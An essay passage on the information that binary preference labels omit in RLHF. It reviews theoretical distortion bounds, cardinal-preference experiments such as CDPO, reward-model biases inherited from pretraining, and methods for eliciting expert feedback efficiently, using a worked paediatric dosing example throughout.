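The problem also disappears if the trainer can reach a third policy that gets both answers right, because the labels favour that policy on both prompts. So the proof matters most when the trainer can't fix every fault at once.

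It also applies only to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If the trainer asked the paediatrician whether she would rather fix the dose or the spelling, her answer would also be binary, and it would show which fault matters more to her. The information is missing here because of the question the trainer asked, not because the answer had only two options. A graded label might also distinguish the two people, if the paediatrician called the right dose "much better" and the publisher called it "slightly better". But with more prompts, the trainer would need to know how many slight improvements are worth a large one.

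Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which two models answer three prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second is better on a minor point in each of the other two, worth 0.2 each time. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, although the first is better by 99.6 in total.

### Questions as voters

Zhao and colleagues go further and ask how much value a trainer could lose. In their model, post-training only chooses which existing ability to use on each question. They compare this to an election in which the abilities are candidates and each question votes for the ability that answers it best.

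Suppose three parents ask for a dose. Two have healthy children, while the third mentions a medicine that suggests liver disease. The policy doesn't detect this detail, so it must give all three the same answer. It can give the dose alone, give the dose with a warning about liver disease, or give no dose and tell the parent to call a doctor. The best answer to each question is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0.

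| Way of answering | Two healthy children | Child with liver disease | Total if second place is worth 0.9 | Total if second place is worth 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose only | Best | Worst | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dose with a warning | Second | Second | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Call a doctor | Worst | Best | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The labels are the same whether second place is worth 0.9 or 0.1, but the best answer changes. A Borda count, which standard RLHF resembles, gives two points here for first place and one for second. "Dose only" wins with four points, against three for the dose with a warning and two for calling a doctor. That choice is correct if second place is worth 0.1, but not if it is worth 0.9. No rule based only on these orderings could be right in both cases.

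For the general case, Zhao and colleagues assume that the trainer has unlimited labels without mistakes and can request labels for new answers throughout training. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, some objective exists for which

$$\frac{\text{best average value the trainer could have reached}}{\text{average value after training}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of abilities and $c$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

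The proof depends on finding groups of questions that the model can't tell apart. Suppose a model has 100 abilities and faces ten such groups of equal size, each with a different best ability. Any policy uses at least one of those ten abilities no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose the choice of ability matters only on the questions which that ability answers best. On those questions, the right ability is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. Each ability is worth about 0.01 on every other question.

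These values are compatible with the labels, because the order of the abilities on each question hasn't changed. The policy's average value is at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using the neglected ability would have given 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, nearly six times as much.

### How realistic is the bound?

The square-root bound requires far more questions than the model has ways of representing them internally. Leaving out a constant factor, the full bound is

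$$\min\left\{\sqrt{|S|},\ \frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi|+|Z|)}+|Z|}\right\}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of possible questions, $|Z|$ is the number of internal representations, and $|\Phi|$ is the number of ways training could assign questions to representations. If the model had a separate representation for each question, the second term would be at most one half. The bound would then tell us nothing, because the ratio can never be less than 1.

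Real models certainly receive more questions than they can represent separately. But Zhao and colleagues count two wordings of the same question as different questions, and answering both the same way does no harm. The loss occurs when a model treats questions that differ in substance as the same, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a large modern model does that.

The number of abilities is also hard to interpret. The worst case requires one ability to be valuable where the others are nearly worthless, which can't happen if most of them are minor variations of one another. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies the same kind of loss when value depends linearly on features that the options share. One claimed advantage of this approach is that adding duplicate options doesn't distort the measure.

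The theorem therefore shows that perfect, unlimited labels can still lead to a poor policy, but it doesn't predict how much performance an ordinary training run would lose. Zhao and colleagues give backtracking as an example of an ability that could suffer in practice. A model that backtracks rechecks its work and revises it, which helps on hard problems but makes easy answers longer. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro, used as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases.

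Human experts might judge differently, and a trainer could hide the working from them or tell them not to penalize it. Still, the result suggests how labels could discourage a useful habit. A policy that checked every dose against the child's weight might lose most comparisons on easy questions, even though the check could prevent a serious overdose on a hard one.

The theory also suggests that a little extra information could prevent most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the ratio below a constant if the trainer also asks some cardinal questions, such as how strong a particular preference is. The number of these questions grows with $\log^2|S|$, so going from 100 abilities to 10,000 would multiply it by only four, while the square-root bound would grow by a factor of ten.

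### Do choice frequencies reveal strength?

Defenders of binary labels can point out that people don't always choose the same answer. If the paediatrician preferred one answer 60% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, a trainer using the Bradley-Terry model could infer that the preferred answer had a larger advantage in the second pair.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this kind of randomness can help a great deal. If one person followed the Bradley-Terry model and compared every pair many times, a trainer could recover the value she places on each answer, apart from an added constant. If each comparison comes from a different person with different values, some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, but it no longer grows with the number of possible answers. The best achievable average value can still exceed the average value after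 training by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where values run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. At $\beta = 1$, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the factor is 1.08. At $\beta = 5$, she does so 99.3% of the time, and the factor is 2.5. Standard RLHF can do worse than this. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival policy, comes very close to the lower bound when $\beta$ is large.

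In this model, the more consistently people choose, the less a trainer can learn about the strength of their preferences. This is a problem for expert feedback, because a competent paediatrician will rarely choose the wrong dose or the wrong spelling, so a trainer can learn little from those choices about how much more the dose matters.

The section on stakes uses invented estimates of expected harm, 20 for answer A's wrong dose and 0.01 for answer B's misspelling. If reward gaps matched those estimates, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that the paediatrician chooses a corrected spelling only 50.25% of the time and the wrong dose about once in 500 million comparisons.

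In reality, she would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases. If she picked the corrected spelling 99% of the time and the corrected dose 99.9% of the time, the best-fitting gaps would be 4.6 and 6.9, so the dose would seem 1.5 times as important as the spelling instead of 2,000 times. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection, using the example of a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice that people reject almost equally often.

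They also point out that real datasets usually have only one label per pair, so there is no frequency to observe. This seems less serious, because a reward model pools similar pairs. If 99 of 100 different spelling corrections won their comparisons, the model could learn a rate of about 99% for spelling corrections in general. The first problem would then remain, since the rate for dose corrections would be almost the same.

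Even when several annotators label the same pair, trainers often keep only the majority's choice and discard how many annotators preferred each option. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems do this before fitting the reward model.

The link between frequency and strength also depends on an assumption about noise that a trainer can't easily check. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the two answers' combined value. Because only the ratio of the values matters, two doses worth 0.9 and 0.1 would give a 90% preference, and so would two spellings worth 0.009 and 0.001. In this version, the lower bound on the worst-case loss grows with $|S|$ rather than $\sqrt{|S|}$.

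Response times can add information without requiring more work from annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that a model using them recovered the size of preferences better than the plain Bradley-Terry model, especially when the timing signal was cleanest. But a paediatrician might recognise a spelling mistake and a tenfold overdose equally quickly, so response times could also fail to show that the overdose is more serious.

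### Are simpler labels more reliable?

Binary labels might still be the better choice if experts make too many mistakes on finer scales. One rough comparison is the maximum information each label can carry. A binary comparison carries at most one bit (*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026), and a choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026), so a seven-grade label carries at most about 2.8 bits.

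Mistakes reduce the amount. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one and the label is wrong 25% of the time, a binary label carries

$$1 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

Comparing 0.19 with 2.8 would be unfair, because the second figure assumes no mistakes and equally common grades. If the expert picks the right one of seven equally common grades only half the time, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other six, her label carries about 0.5 bits. That would fall to 0.19 bits if she were right only 35% of the time. Real mistakes probably fall mostly on neighbouring grades, which would preserve more information.

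So finer labels can be much less accurate than binary ones and still contain more information. They would not be worth collecting if choosing a grade took several times as long or made experts worse at choosing the better answer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explains that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores. This is a reason not to ask for a score out of ten for each answer. It is a weaker reason not to ask how much better one answer is than the other, since the expert is still comparing answers and a trainer can ignore the grade if it proves unreliable.

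But counting bits doesn't show whether the information is useful. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* observes, a small amount of information about which candidate to select can make a large difference to the score. Choosing between the two policies in Whitfill and Slocum's proof takes one bit. A million labels ranking the answers could contain thousands of bits about other things without including that bit.

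### What the reward model may already know

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a lot of text about medicines, so it may represent 1,500 mg as a dangerous dose before it is trained on any labels. When trained on the paediatrician's preference for B over A, it could raise B's score by much more than it would for a spelling correction. If the prompt made the purpose clear, it might even treat the paediatrician's and the publisher's requests differently.

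This seems to me the most serious reply to the impossibility results, because those results concern what a trainer can learn from labels alone. The labels still omit how large and how harmful errors are, but according to this reply, pretraining supplies that information.

Pretraining affects reward models' scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma language models. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about personal achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one ranked variations of "Love" highest, although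 the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that each reward model favoured text from its own base model slightly more than other reward models did, even when the models were separated by their training data.

These studies show that reward models inherit values and preferences, but not that they inherit accurate estimates of how serious errors are. If two base models can produce different priorities from the same labels, a trainer who relies on pretraining is letting the choice of base model settle the trade-offs, and an expert may agree with the priorities of one model or of neither.

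Other evidence gives little reason to assume that the inherited priorities match people's. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of general concepts with human rankings. The average Kendall correlation was 0.29, which means that the models and humans ranked about 65% of pairs the same way. The human raters had extra context such as images, so perfect agreement was unlikely, and the test didn't involve medical errors. But the models also disagreed with one another; their average correlation was 0.55.

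A reward model may also represent a distinction and still fail to use it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank two answers the wrong way round, even if every annotator preferred the same one, when it calculates scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so many comparisons that favour one set can outweigh a few that favour another. If thousands of labels favour fluent prose, for example, the best overall fit might score answer A above answer B even though every paediatrician preferred B. Most modern reward models adjust their features during training, so the simple version of the proof doesn't apply to them directly, though later work extends the result to richer models.

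The obvious test is to train a reward model on binary labels and check whether its score gaps match how important people think each improvement is.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ran a version of this test. They asked people to choose the better of two answers and state their willingness to pay for it, meaning the most they would spend to get it instead of the worse one.

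Money has an advantage over grades because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums. The labelers didn't pay, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were usually not very different. For some of the data, they instead asked labelers to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of chatbot answers, made by five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The labelers reported that stating a value lengthened each task by roughly 6% to 10%. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed about 67% of the time.

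Only one labeler values each pair in the training data. To make the values comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's values by their standard deviation. This corrects for one labeler naming larger sums than another, but it would also hide a real difference if one labeler happened to receive pairs with more serious errors.

Their examples suggest that the values reflect how much better one answer is than the other. The labeler gave 6.34 to a useful list of data structures when the other answer was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. It gave 0.13 to an explanation of "nuclear family" that was slightly more formal and informative than the other.

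They then trained policies with Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), which minimizes

$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift, and $w$ is the stated value of getting answer $y'$ instead of $y$. The first two terms give the reward gap that the policy implies, and training pushes that gap towards $w$. An improvement worth 6.34 therefore requires a much larger gap than one worth 0.13, whereas DPO gives both pairs the same target.

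CDPO's squared error in predicting stated values was 55.92% lower than DPO's on held-out pairs. This is evidence against both the Bradley-Terry reply and the prior-knowledge reply, because the DPO policy also started from a pretrained language model and still predicted the values less well. But CDPO trained directly on the measure used in the test. A DPO policy could rank improvements correctly by importance and still have a large error because its gaps were on a different scale. A fairer comparison would rescale DPO's gaps first, or measure only how well each method ordered the improvements.

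Whitfill and Slocum also make a weak argument that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the stated values don't follow a logistic distribution. The model assumes logistic noise when someone repeatedly compares the same two answers, so the gaps between answers don't have to follow a logistic distribution across different pairs.

### Does training on stated values produce a better policy?

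Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment closely resembles their proof. They took two models whose answers differed on only three prompts and asked labelers for binary labels, stated values and an overall choice between the models. In this setting, DPO amounts to a majority vote over the three prompts, while CDPO adds up the stated values.

Across 401 cases, CDPO favoured the model that the labeler preferred 90.27% of the time and DPO did so 83.29% of the time. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a labeler could like both models equally.)

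This is good evidence that people's stated values reflect their overall priorities. It also shows that a simple count of wins was enough in most cases. But the same labelers supplied both the values and the final choices, so the experiment tests whether their judgements are consistent, not whether they are correct.

The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences simulated by a reward model. CDPO received the exact reward gap for each pair, while DPO received only the preferred answer. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a trainer could collect only a tenth as much of it. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulated values had no mistakes and the experiment did not measure how much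 labelers' imperfect values would help.

The third experiment used the real CardinalPrefs data. The first five rows of the table show how often the policy's implied rewards ranked two answers in the same order as the labeler did (chance is 50%). The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which differences were important and which were matters of substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
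| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did no better overall, but it did slightly better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as the argument predicts. That trade-off would be good for answering a parent's question about medicine.

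But the evidence is thin. Both methods did little better than chance overall and worse than chance on differences of substance. The two style percentages equal 6/9 and 5/9, so the style comparison may rest on very few pairs. The win rate on Arena Hard rose by 55% in relative terms, but by only 2.1 percentage points, or about ten more wins on a test of 500 requests. The paper gives standard errors only for the first experiment.

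The results also changed a great deal with $\beta$. These are the same measures at three settings:

| Setting | All pairs, DPO | All pairs, CDPO | Weighted by stated value, DPO | Weighted by stated value, CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| β = 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| β = 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting, but changing $\beta$ often made more difference than changing the method, and an accuracy of 34% is well below chance. The two methods were almost equal on tests with fixed answers. For example, they scored 56.7% and 56.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

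The case that binary labels omit important information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this remedy works. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers also weren't specialists, and they received bonuses for agreeing with one another. A labeler who didn't know the right dose of paracetamol might have offered a large sum for answer A because it was fluently written, and CDPO would then have given that mistake more weight than an ordinary label would.

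## How to ask experts for this information efficiently

Plain labels leave out much of what the paediatrician knows, so a trainer who wants the rest has to ask her for it. She probably spends much of her time on each task reading. The annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues took about as long to mark errors by type as to give ordinary preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported that stating a value added only 6% to 10% to each task. So asking one more question about an answer she has just read should usually take less of her time than showing her a new one. But extra questions do add up, as they did for the raters in the image study by Collins and colleagues.

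### What each kind of question yields

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, timed professional translators as they marked errors and then gave an overall score. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, recorded how professional translators corrected machine translations. The table combines results from both studies with figures for comparison (Collins and colleagues; Whitfill and Slocum), graded comparison (*HelpSteer2-Preference*) and rubrics (Akyürek and colleagues). A dash means that the table has no figure, though someone may have measured one.

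| Question | What it yields | Time | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Which answer is better | 53 seconds per pair of images | 67% of pairs |
| Graded comparison | Roughly how much better it is | — | Weighted kappa of 0.49 |
| Absolute rating | Quality on a fixed scale | — | Correlation of 0.38 |
| Marked span | Where the error is, and its severity | 58 seconds per segment of about 18 words, including a rating | Correlation of 0.33 |
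| Edit | Where the error is, and the fix | — | 73% for edited characters |
| Written critique | The kind of error, the reason and often the fix | — | — |
| Rubric | What to check in every answer | — | Second experts accepted 94% of criteria |
| Stated probability | How sure the expert is | — | — |

The agreement figures use different measures, so they don't rank the question types. For a stated probability, calibration is a better test than agreement.

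The choice of annotators can matter more than the form of the question. *Error Span Annotation* repeated an earlier evaluation with the same MQM scheme but different annotators. The original annotators had marked seven times as many errors per segment as the new ones, which the paper attributes mainly to the difference between the two groups. A trainer should therefore time a few paediatricians on real answers before basing a budget on translators' figures.

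*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) estimates how much information scores and comments add to binary preferences. On HelpSteer3 data, they added only a little, and binary preferences contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference. But this test favours binary labels because the goal was to recover a preference. A comment such as "The dose ignores the child's weight" adds little to the verdict that B beats A, but it helps a lot in deciding what the policy should change. The survey likewise recommends written feedback for targeted improvements and binary labels for general ones.

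Rankings can save experts some reading. If the paediatrician reads answers A, B and C once and puts them in order, the trainer gets three comparisons. Ranking $m$ answers gives $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, though the task becomes harder as the list grows.

### Differences that are easy to miss

A quick comparison is poor value if the expert overlooks the important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding attention to the Bradley-Terry formula:

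$$\log\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = \eta + \beta\,(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is any pull towards one answer for other reasons, such as its format.

Suppose $\eta$ is zero. If two answers differ by 0.4 and the expert pays full attention ($\beta = 1$), she picks the better one 60% of the time. She picks the better one just as often if they differ by 4 but she is skimming ($\beta = 0.1$). The labels look the same, so a standard reward model would learn a small gap from both pairs, even if one answer in the second pair contained a dangerous dose in fluent prose.

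In this model, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with $1/\beta^2$ when the difference is small. Ten times as much attention can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about 100. Placing the formulary beside the answer, or asking the paediatrician to check the dose before she chooses, may be a better use of money than a second batch of quick comparisons.

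Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose people compare each pair among three answers 100 times. The best answer's advantages are subtle, so it beats each of the others only 52 times. The second-best is obviously better than the worst and beats it 62 times. The majority is right about every pair, but the second-best answer has 110 total wins and the best has 104, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks the second-best first.

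Xing also found more cycles in human votes on chatbots than sampling noise would explain. In a cycle, one model tends to beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first, so no single set of scores fits the votes. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

### Treating every reply as a choice

To compare question types, a trainer needs a common measure of how much each reply reveals. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides one by treating every reply as a choice from a set of options. The paper is about robots, but the idea also works for written answers.

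It requires a list of the replies the expert could have given and a rule, called a grounding, that links each reply to the behaviour it recommends. The model then assumes that she tends to choose replies that lead to higher rewards:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

where $c^*$ is her reply, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $\psi$ is the grounding, and $\beta$ is now how reliably she picks the best option. With two answers and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Other questions have different options:

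| Question | Options | What the reply recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two answers | The answer she picks |
| Edit | All the edits she could make | The edited answer |
| Written critique | All the comments she could make | Any answer that fits her comment |
| "Good" or "bad" | Those two words | The answer itself, or the one she expected instead |
| Rubric | All the rubrics she could write | The answers a policy would give if it followed the rubric |

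Considering what else the expert could have said can prevent misreadings. "Don't tell them 1,500 mg" is consistent with giving no dose at all, but if the paediatrician had wanted a refusal, she would probably have asked for one. In the rubric row, her rubric counts as evidence of what she wants in the cases she had in mind, not as a complete statement of it.

Suppose an answer gives the right dose but has four faults: it omits the daily limit, doesn't say when to call a doctor, has spelling mistakes and sounds curt. The trainer believes that correcting one of these is worth 3 to the paediatrician and correcting the others is worth nothing, but doesn't know which one matters. All four are equally likely, so the trainer's uncertainty is 2 bits.

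The trainer could ask her to correct one fault. With $\beta = 1$, she picks the important one with probability

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+3} \approx 0.87$$

and each of the others with probability 0.04. Her reply lowers the uncertainty from 2 bits to 0.76, so it provides 1.24 bits.

Alternatively, the trainer could show her two corrected versions, one with the daily limit added and one with the spelling fixed. She would pick the version with the limit 95% of the time if the missing limit matters most, 5% if the spelling does, and 50% if one of the other two faults does. This comparison provides only 0.36 bits of information on average, so the edit provides more information per minute unless it takes more than about 3.4 times as long. Asking her to compare A with B would provide almost no information, because she would reject the one with the wrong dose whichever of the four faults mattered most.

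Her edit is informative because she can make only one. If she could correct everything, she would probably fix all four faults, and the trainer wouldn't learn which mattered most. This is why it is useful to ask, "If you could change one thing, what would it be?"

A trainer can use the same calculation to choose the next question, taking the expert's time into account. In small simulated tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first, while comparisons became better once the robot had a rough estimate of what people wanted. For the parent's question, that suggests having the paediatrician write a few good answers before she compares close ones.

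The weak point is the list of options, which the trainer usually has to guess. If the form doesn't let the paediatrician add text, the absence of the daily limit doesn't mean she thinks it's unimportant. Her choice of question type can also be informative. If she rewrote the answer when she could have given it a quick grade, she probably thought the original was poor.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

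Information about the reward is useful only if it leads to better behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested this with simulated feedback in ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one with a robot arm, and three about driving. None involved language models. The researchers compared six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two short stretches of behaviour
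- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, in which the expert policy does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups.

Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally worked best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. When the researchers added mistakes to the feedback, descriptions were more robust than ratings or ordinary comparisons. A description is like a rule such as "answers that give a dose without asking the child's weight are bad", which covers many answers at once.

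This is only weak evidence that trainers should ask experts for general rules. The simulation calculated each description from the true rewards, and a paediatrician can't average over thousands of answers in her head. The study also used 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, regardless of how long a person would need to provide them. A trainer needs to know which kind is most useful per hour of an expert's time.

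Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback wasn't reliably better than using one. It matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than the average kind in a walking task. Preliminary experiments suggested that selected combinations worked better than all six, which is some reason to choose questions carefully.

### Examples, rubrics and unstated rules

An anchored scale gives an example of each grade, so experts don't have to work out what "moderate" means. For the size of a dose error, the anchors might be 165 mg for small, 300 mg for moderate and 1,500 mg for large. The anchors could also help an expert stay consistent over several weeks.

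A rubric saves time if the expert writes it once for a type of task and uses it many times. Suppose the paediatrician needs 40 minutes to write criteria for questions about children's medicines, and the rubric saves one minute per answer. After 40 answers, it has saved as much time as it took to write. It reaches that point sooner if a model or a less expensive reviewer can apply the simple criteria, such as whether the answer states the daily limit.

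Both methods assume that experts can explain how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. Each expert described their background, their criteria and their reasoning about some examples. The researchers then edited an 8-billion-parameter language model using a few scored proposals and different amounts of this information, and checked how often it predicted the expert's exact score.

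Adding the experts' stated criteria to their background improved the match for one expert by 2 points, left it unchanged for another, and lowered it for the other seven by as much as 13 points. With their reasoning included as well, the match was better than with background alone for one expert, the same for one and worse for seven.

The experts may have relied on judgements they couldn't put into words. They also answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some of their stated criteria may have been explanations they thought of afterwards. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so as few as eight cases may have been rescored.

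A larger model, or one that read the criteria in its prompt, might have used them better. Judging business proposals also depends more on taste than judging doses does. The model predicted scores for technical validity, market size and specificity about a third of the time, but for innovativeness only 4%. A written rule is probably enough for "states the daily limit", but "reassures the parent without playing down the danger" also needs examples.

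The experiment also suggests that a few well-chosen examples can help. Editing the model with one scored proposal raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and six gave the best average, 25.4%. One example added between 2.5 and 8 points, depending on which proposal the researchers used. These results come from a model rather than human raters, but they support choosing anchors by trial instead of collecting a long list.

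A trainer can test a rubric, such as a list of error categories, by applying it to a small sample and comparing the results with the paediatrician's overall verdicts. If the two often disagree, the rubric needs changing.

### Correcting a model's draft

An expert may work faster if a model drafts the critique and she corrects it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early model of this kind from 2024, pointed out bugs in code. Reviewers who worked with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did on its own.

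In later experiments with translators, draft annotations saved little time. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GPT-4 marked likely errors, and professional translators corrected the marks before giving their own overall score. The average time per segment fell from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but mainly because the drafts more than tripled the number of marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, correcting automatic annotations took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese-to-English translation and 2% less for English-to-German.

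The translators agreed more when they had drafts. The correlation between two translators' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. When the same translators repeated their work two months later, the correlation with their earlier scores was 0.49 with drafts and 0.22 without.

A trainer could save more of the experts' time by not asking them to check answers in which the model finds no errors. That would have cut the translators' work by almost a quarter and changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. But translators marked at least one error in 12% of the segments that GPT-4 had left unmarked. Missing those errors hardly affects an average over many translations, but one missed error in a child's dose could be serious. A trainer should use this shortcut only where a missed error would do little harm.

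### How drafts influence experts

Experts may follow a draft instead of checking it. Sarti and colleagues studied this with 42 professional translators. Of these, 24 corrected draft translations of the same English texts, half of them working in Italian and half in Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from one of two automatic methods or highlights showing what several earlier translators had changed.

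No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly with them than they later did without them, and some took up to twice as long. On social media posts, the same proportion worked faster with highlights. Each condition had only three translators per language, so individual differences could explain some of these results.

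The highlights also changed how much people edited. Italian translators changed 12% to 16% of the text with highlights, up from about 5% without them, while Dutch translators changed 9% to 11%, down from 14%.

The researchers checked whether the highlights marked real problems by comparing them with the edits of translators who hadn't seen them. In Italian, those translators were 2.8 to 6 times as likely to change highlighted text as other text, so the highlights often marked real problems. In Dutch, the ratio was 1.8 to 2.6 for translators who hadn't seen the highlights and 2.5 to 4.3 for those who had. Seeing the highlights seems to have made the Dutch translators more likely to edit the marked words.

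That influence can be useful. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as changed numbers and reversed statements, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. Yet most translators said afterwards that the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would have missed. So a trainer can't find out whether a draft influenced an expert just by asking her.

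Greater agreement doesn't show that ratings are more accurate either. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), people rated chatbot replies, saw GPT-4's list of problems and could then revise their ratings. Their ratings moved towards GPT-4's, and agreement improved. The raters may have noticed real problems, or they may all have copied GPT-4. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) is more reassuring. Annotators who labelled videos with AI suggestions agreed with one another more than those without them (0.67 compared with 0.62, where 1 is perfect) and stayed just as close to the consensus. But comparing labels with the consensus can't detect a mistake that the consensus shares.

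People are also much better at catching some errors than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. Workers with more favourable views of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

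The order used in *Soda-Eval* is a sensible protection. The expert gives her own verdict, then sees the draft, and the trainer keeps both versions. The trainer can also plant known mistakes in drafts and withhold drafts for a random share of answers. If the paediatrician finds missing daily limits less often when she has a draft, the drafts are making her less careful.

### When a follow-up is worth asking

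A follow-up question is worth the expert's time only if her reply could change a label, its weight or the correction used in training. If a question takes 30 seconds and one reply in 20 changes something, the expert spends ten minutes per change. Asking it only where one reply in four changes something reduces that to two minutes.

Follow-ups can also affect the first reply, because experts learn which replies lead to more work. Beck and colleagues required some of their workers to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those workers marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower. The trade-off would be worse in medicine, where accepting a wrong dose usually does more harm than questioning a right one.

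One solution is to collect verdicts on a whole batch before asking any follow-ups, but then the expert has to read many answers twice. It's probably better to give her a small task even when she accepts an answer, so that accepting isn't the quickest way to finish.

Skipping questions can also leave gaps in the data. If the form included the harm question only after a wrong dose, the trainer would never learn how serious the paediatrician considers a missing limit. Asking every question about a random 5% of answers would reveal such gaps and show whether the skip rules are sensible.

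### A form for answer A

This form puts the paediatrician's own verdict first and skips anything a program can work out. Question 5 uses the invented estimates from the earlier calculation of answer A's stakes.

| Question | Reason for asking it at this point | When to skip it | Reply for answer A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Would you let a parent receive this answer? | She decides before a draft can influence her. | Never. | No. |
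| 2. Highlight the most serious fault and choose its type. | The remaining questions need to refer to a particular fault. | She accepted the answer. | "1,500 mg": factual error. |
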